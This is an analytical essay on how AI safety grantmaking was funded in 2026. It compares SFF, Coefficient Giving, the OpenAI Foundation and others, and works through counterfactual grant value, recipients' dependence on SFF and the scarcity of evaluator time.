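Nobody on the platform can block another donor's grant, although Lightcone may refuse to process one. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried in November about a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave many individuals budgets to distribute. FTX later collapsed in a fraud scandal. Young set the fraud aside and asked which grants had done harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better. Open criticism among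 evaluators is the platform's main protection, but an immediate grant can go out before anyone can criticise it.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on the round. The $15 million to $25 million figure was Habryka's forecast from July, not the amount the funders gave. It is too early to know whether the recipients will do better than those a foundation would have chosen.

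## The round's weight among AI safety funders

SFF expected Tallinn to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, which is 1 to 2 percent of what the main private funders of AI safety expect to commit this year. In 2025, SFF's share was about 7 percent. Tallinn's giving has held steady while the other funders have greatly increased theirs.

### What other funders give

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, or about $11 million a day. At that rate, it would commit the amount SFF estimates for its 2026 round in two to four days. Its largest AI safety grant,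 $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, exceeds the total of SFF's twelve earlier rounds.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers the other main funders, though many of its figures are best guesses. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, gives its own figure for 2025. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Manifund is a platform that gives individuals budgets to distribute.

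| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | its own forecast of commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $50 million | $350 million | first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | guess from early announcements |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | plan in a job advertisement |
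| SFF, Tallinn's money only | $34 million | $34 million | Main Round recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | forecast before its first round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | guess |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | first half of the year, doubled |
| Total | about $480 million | about $1.8 billion | |

The totals are rough because some money appears twice, as funders give through one another, and because the figures for SFF and Longview include some work outside AI. Adding Moskovitz's $29 million to SFF's row would raise its 2026 share to about 3.5 percent, but some of that money may already be in Coefficient Giving's figure.

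The table leaves out all government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, as well as the AI companies' own safety teams and a few smaller funders. So SFF's share of all AI safety spending is smaller still.

### Promised money and paid money

Funders can take years to pay out a commitment. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Spread evenly, that $138 million comes to about $58 million a year. Of Tallinn's $34 million, $9 million is conditional because it consists of Matching Pledges.

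The difference is much larger at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares or rights to them, and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ("OpenAI's non-profit foundation reaches $167 billion in assets, becoming America's largest charity by assets").

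Much of this money is for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists $50 million for 163 local non-profits. The programme closest to AI safety is "AI resilience". In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If these four areas received equal amounts, the safety of AI models would get about $33 million, almost the same as Tallinn's contribution to the Main Round.

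Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually become some of the field's largest donors. All seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, which Forbes estimated at $3.7 billion each, according to Fortune (2026). The pledges would total about $21 billion, based on an estimate that predates a large rise in the company's valuation. If the founders gave 1 percent of that sum to AI safety each year, that would be about $200 million, five times the top of SFF's range, but they have not said they will. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, so some of them already have cash to donate.

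Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. Tallinn also holds a stake in Anthropic, so SFF might not be able to replace the lost funding if AI shares collapsed.

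Some smaller calls in 2026 resemble SFF's in size. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million, about as much as SFF's three Theme Rounds together, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis expected the first application to take less than an hour and final decisions no more than eight weeks. The grantmaking.ai platform, a public database of AI safety projects, launched a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

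### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual value of a grant is the good that happens with it minus the good that would have happened without it. Two grants of the same size to equally good charities can have very different counterfactual values if another donor was about to fund one of the charities.

Suppose a Recommender can direct $500,000 to one of two projects. A laboratory that tests AI models would do 10 units of good per $100,000, and a campaign for stricter AI laws would do 7. With the full $500,000, the laboratory would do 50 units and the campaign 35, so the laboratory looks like the better choice.

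But a large foundation would have given the laboratory the $500,000 anyway. The Recommender's grant therefore leaves the laboratory's work unchanged and frees the foundation to spend $500,000 on its next-best project. That project does 4 units of good per $100,000, so the grant's counterfactual value is 20 units. If nobody else would fund the campaign, a grant to it is worth the full 35 units, and the Recommender should choose it even though it is the weaker project.

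Usually the Recommender can only guess what the foundation will do. If the chance that it would step in is *p*, the expected value of funding the laboratory is:

50(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 50 − 30*p*

This equals 35 when *p* is 0.5. The Recommender should fund the laboratory if the foundation has a less than 50% chance of funding it, and the campaign otherwise.

The answer also depends on how well the foundation would use the money it saved. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so an extra $500,000 might sit unspent for a long time. If the saved money did only 1 unit of good per $100,000, the laboratory grant would be worth 50 − 45*p*, and the Recommender should prefer the campaign once *p* exceeded one third. But a foundation short of staff is also less likely to find time to fund the laboratory, which lowers *p*.

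If the foundation would have paid a year later, an SFF grant gives the laboratory an extra year of work, which could be valuable if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

### Funding what Good Ventures won't

This reasoning matters most for Good Ventures because it is such a large funder. Zach therefore wanted SFF's Recommenders to think harder about what Good Ventures would fund, and to favour good projects that it refuses to fund.

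Right-of-centre policy work may be one such area. A contributor to *lukeprog's quick takes*, an online discussion of Good Ventures' limits, argued that such an important funder should be open about what it won't support, but did not criticise it for declining work that conflicts with its donors' values. Someone who learned that Good Ventures wouldn't fund a subject might decide to earn money and fund it instead of working on it directly.

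The same lack of information makes it hard for SFF's Recommenders to act on Zach's advice. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so Recommenders have no public list of applications to check. It also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, according to a letter from its chief executive. A project that Good Ventures refuses may therefore still get money from another donor through the same staff.

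Zach's worry about adverse selection applies here too. Recommenders would usually have to ask Coefficient Giving why it refused a project, because one refused for its politics may be excellent, but one refused for its incompetent leaders isn't worth funding.

In *GiveWell*, a critical essay on the charity evaluator, Hoffman warns that asking who else would have paid can lead people to overlook important considerations. One is independence. A laboratory that gets all its money from one foundation may hesitate to criticise it, and could close if the foundation changed its mind. A grant from Tallinn could reduce both risks even if it added nothing to the laboratory's budget.

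Donors can also end up waiting for each other. *GiveWell and partial funding* raises concerns about GiveWell's 2015 advice on splitting the cost of charities with other donors, interpreting it as telling donors to give no more than their fair share. If Tallinn and Good Ventures each held back, hoping the other would pay, a project they both liked could go unfunded. This is less concerning if Good Ventures is happy for others to fund around it, as Zach says it often is.

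Zach's advice seems right for large, well-known research groups, where another funder is likely to step in. For a small project that no big foundation has looked at, *p* is probably low, and the Recommender can mostly judge the project on its merits.

### Who depends on SFF?

Lightcone Infrastructure probably relies on SFF more than most recipients do. Its running costs are around $3 million a year, and SFF's 2025 recommendation of $1.3 million equalled more than two-fifths of that. In 2026 SFF recommended $3.7 million for Lightcone, but $3 million of that came from Moskovitz, so Lightcone now depends more on SFF's process than on Tallinn's money.

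Redwood Research's support from Coefficient Giving would average at least $35 million a year, more than Tallinn gave to all 115 entries in the 2026 Main Round combined. Established research groups with this much funding could easily manage without SFF.

Campaigns to restrict AI have fewer obvious funders besides SFF. The bulletin lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among Tallinn's priorities, and Longview Philanthropy describes American policy advocacy as underfunded. But Moskovitz contributed to the $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, and Coefficient Giving has hired a new head of AI policy in Washington, so even this work does not depend on Tallinn alone. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka called SFF "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. If he is right, some of the projects with the fewest other funders can't count on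 SFF either.

Manifund's account of its past grants includes two young organisations that SFF supported. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, had received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before Manifund's contributors added $335,000. Neuronpedia, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, got its first $2,500 through Manifund and later received donations from SFF and three other funders. SFF was one of several funders in both cases, and the account does not show that either organisation would have failed without SFF's support.

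Recipients' own accounts would be better evidence. Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, used a $7,200 grant from Manifund to fund five weeks of work and later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. He called the grant "absolutely clutch". SFF doesn't ask recipients for reports, so it has no collection of such accounts. The groups that dropped off its list in 2026 could provide a rough test of how much recipients depend on it. The AI Policy Institute, for example, was recommended for $1.6 million in 2025. If it replaces that money without cutting staff, it was less dependent on SFF than the size of the recommendation suggests.

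### Is evaluators' time scarcer than money?

Coefficient Giving has more money than its staff can easily give away. According to the bulletin, it has 70 AI safety staff, so each would account for about $14 million of its $1 billion. Someone who works 1,500 hours a year would have to commit about $9,500 an hour. At that rate, staff would have less than three hours for a $25,000 grant, including reading the application, checking the applicant's claims and arranging payment, which is too little time to evaluate it.

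SFF's biggest competitor has responded with bigger grants and faster decisions. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. SFF used to be unusual in letting one enthusiast direct a large grant, but this competitor now does something similar without SFF's five-month wait.

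Manifund argues that part-time evaluators can help because "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". These evaluators know people and projects that a foundation's staff have never heard of. This is also a good argument for SFF's Recommenders, most of whom would not become full-time grantmakers. But SFF asks for little of their time. The 2026 Main Round allocated about $175,000 for each hour SFF requested from Recommenders, roughly 18 times the rate at Coefficient Giving. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since many Recommenders worked longer than SFF asked and the Speculators had already done some of the screening. Recommenders also tend to have important jobs in AI safety, and reviewing applications takes time away from that work.

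Manifund's best example of an early grant is $143,000 for Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund estimates that its stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than its regranting programme has given out in total. That estimate measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not how much safer AI has become, and Manifund chose the example because it turned out well. Still, the example shows that a small grant can create something a large foundation wants to support.

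Good projects still go unfunded. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. SFF's Recommenders saw uses for another $15 million in 2025. The funding gap may be widest for the smallest projects, because the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, about as much as SFF recommended in 2025.

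Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began with about $1 million. EA Funds, which runs it, believes the field could use several times that amount for early-stage projects. It thinks the field now lacks organisations most, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. EA Funds has an interest in this conclusion because it is raising money for such work, but Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff makes the claim plausible.

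The two views are compatible because money is plentiful for organisations that a large foundation already knows, but scarce for those too small, new or politically awkward to get its attention. SFF's grants fall between those of large foundations and small funds in size. Its median recommendation in 2026 was $329,000, while the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and $26,000 at Manifund in 2025. A researcher who needs $25,000 is usually better off with a smaller fund, especially since SFF requires a fiscal sponsor.

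If the expected billions arrive, SFF's share of the field's money will shrink further, but the grants it makes now could become more valuable. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. A group that starts with $300,000 from SFF in late 2026 might be able to use several million by 2028.
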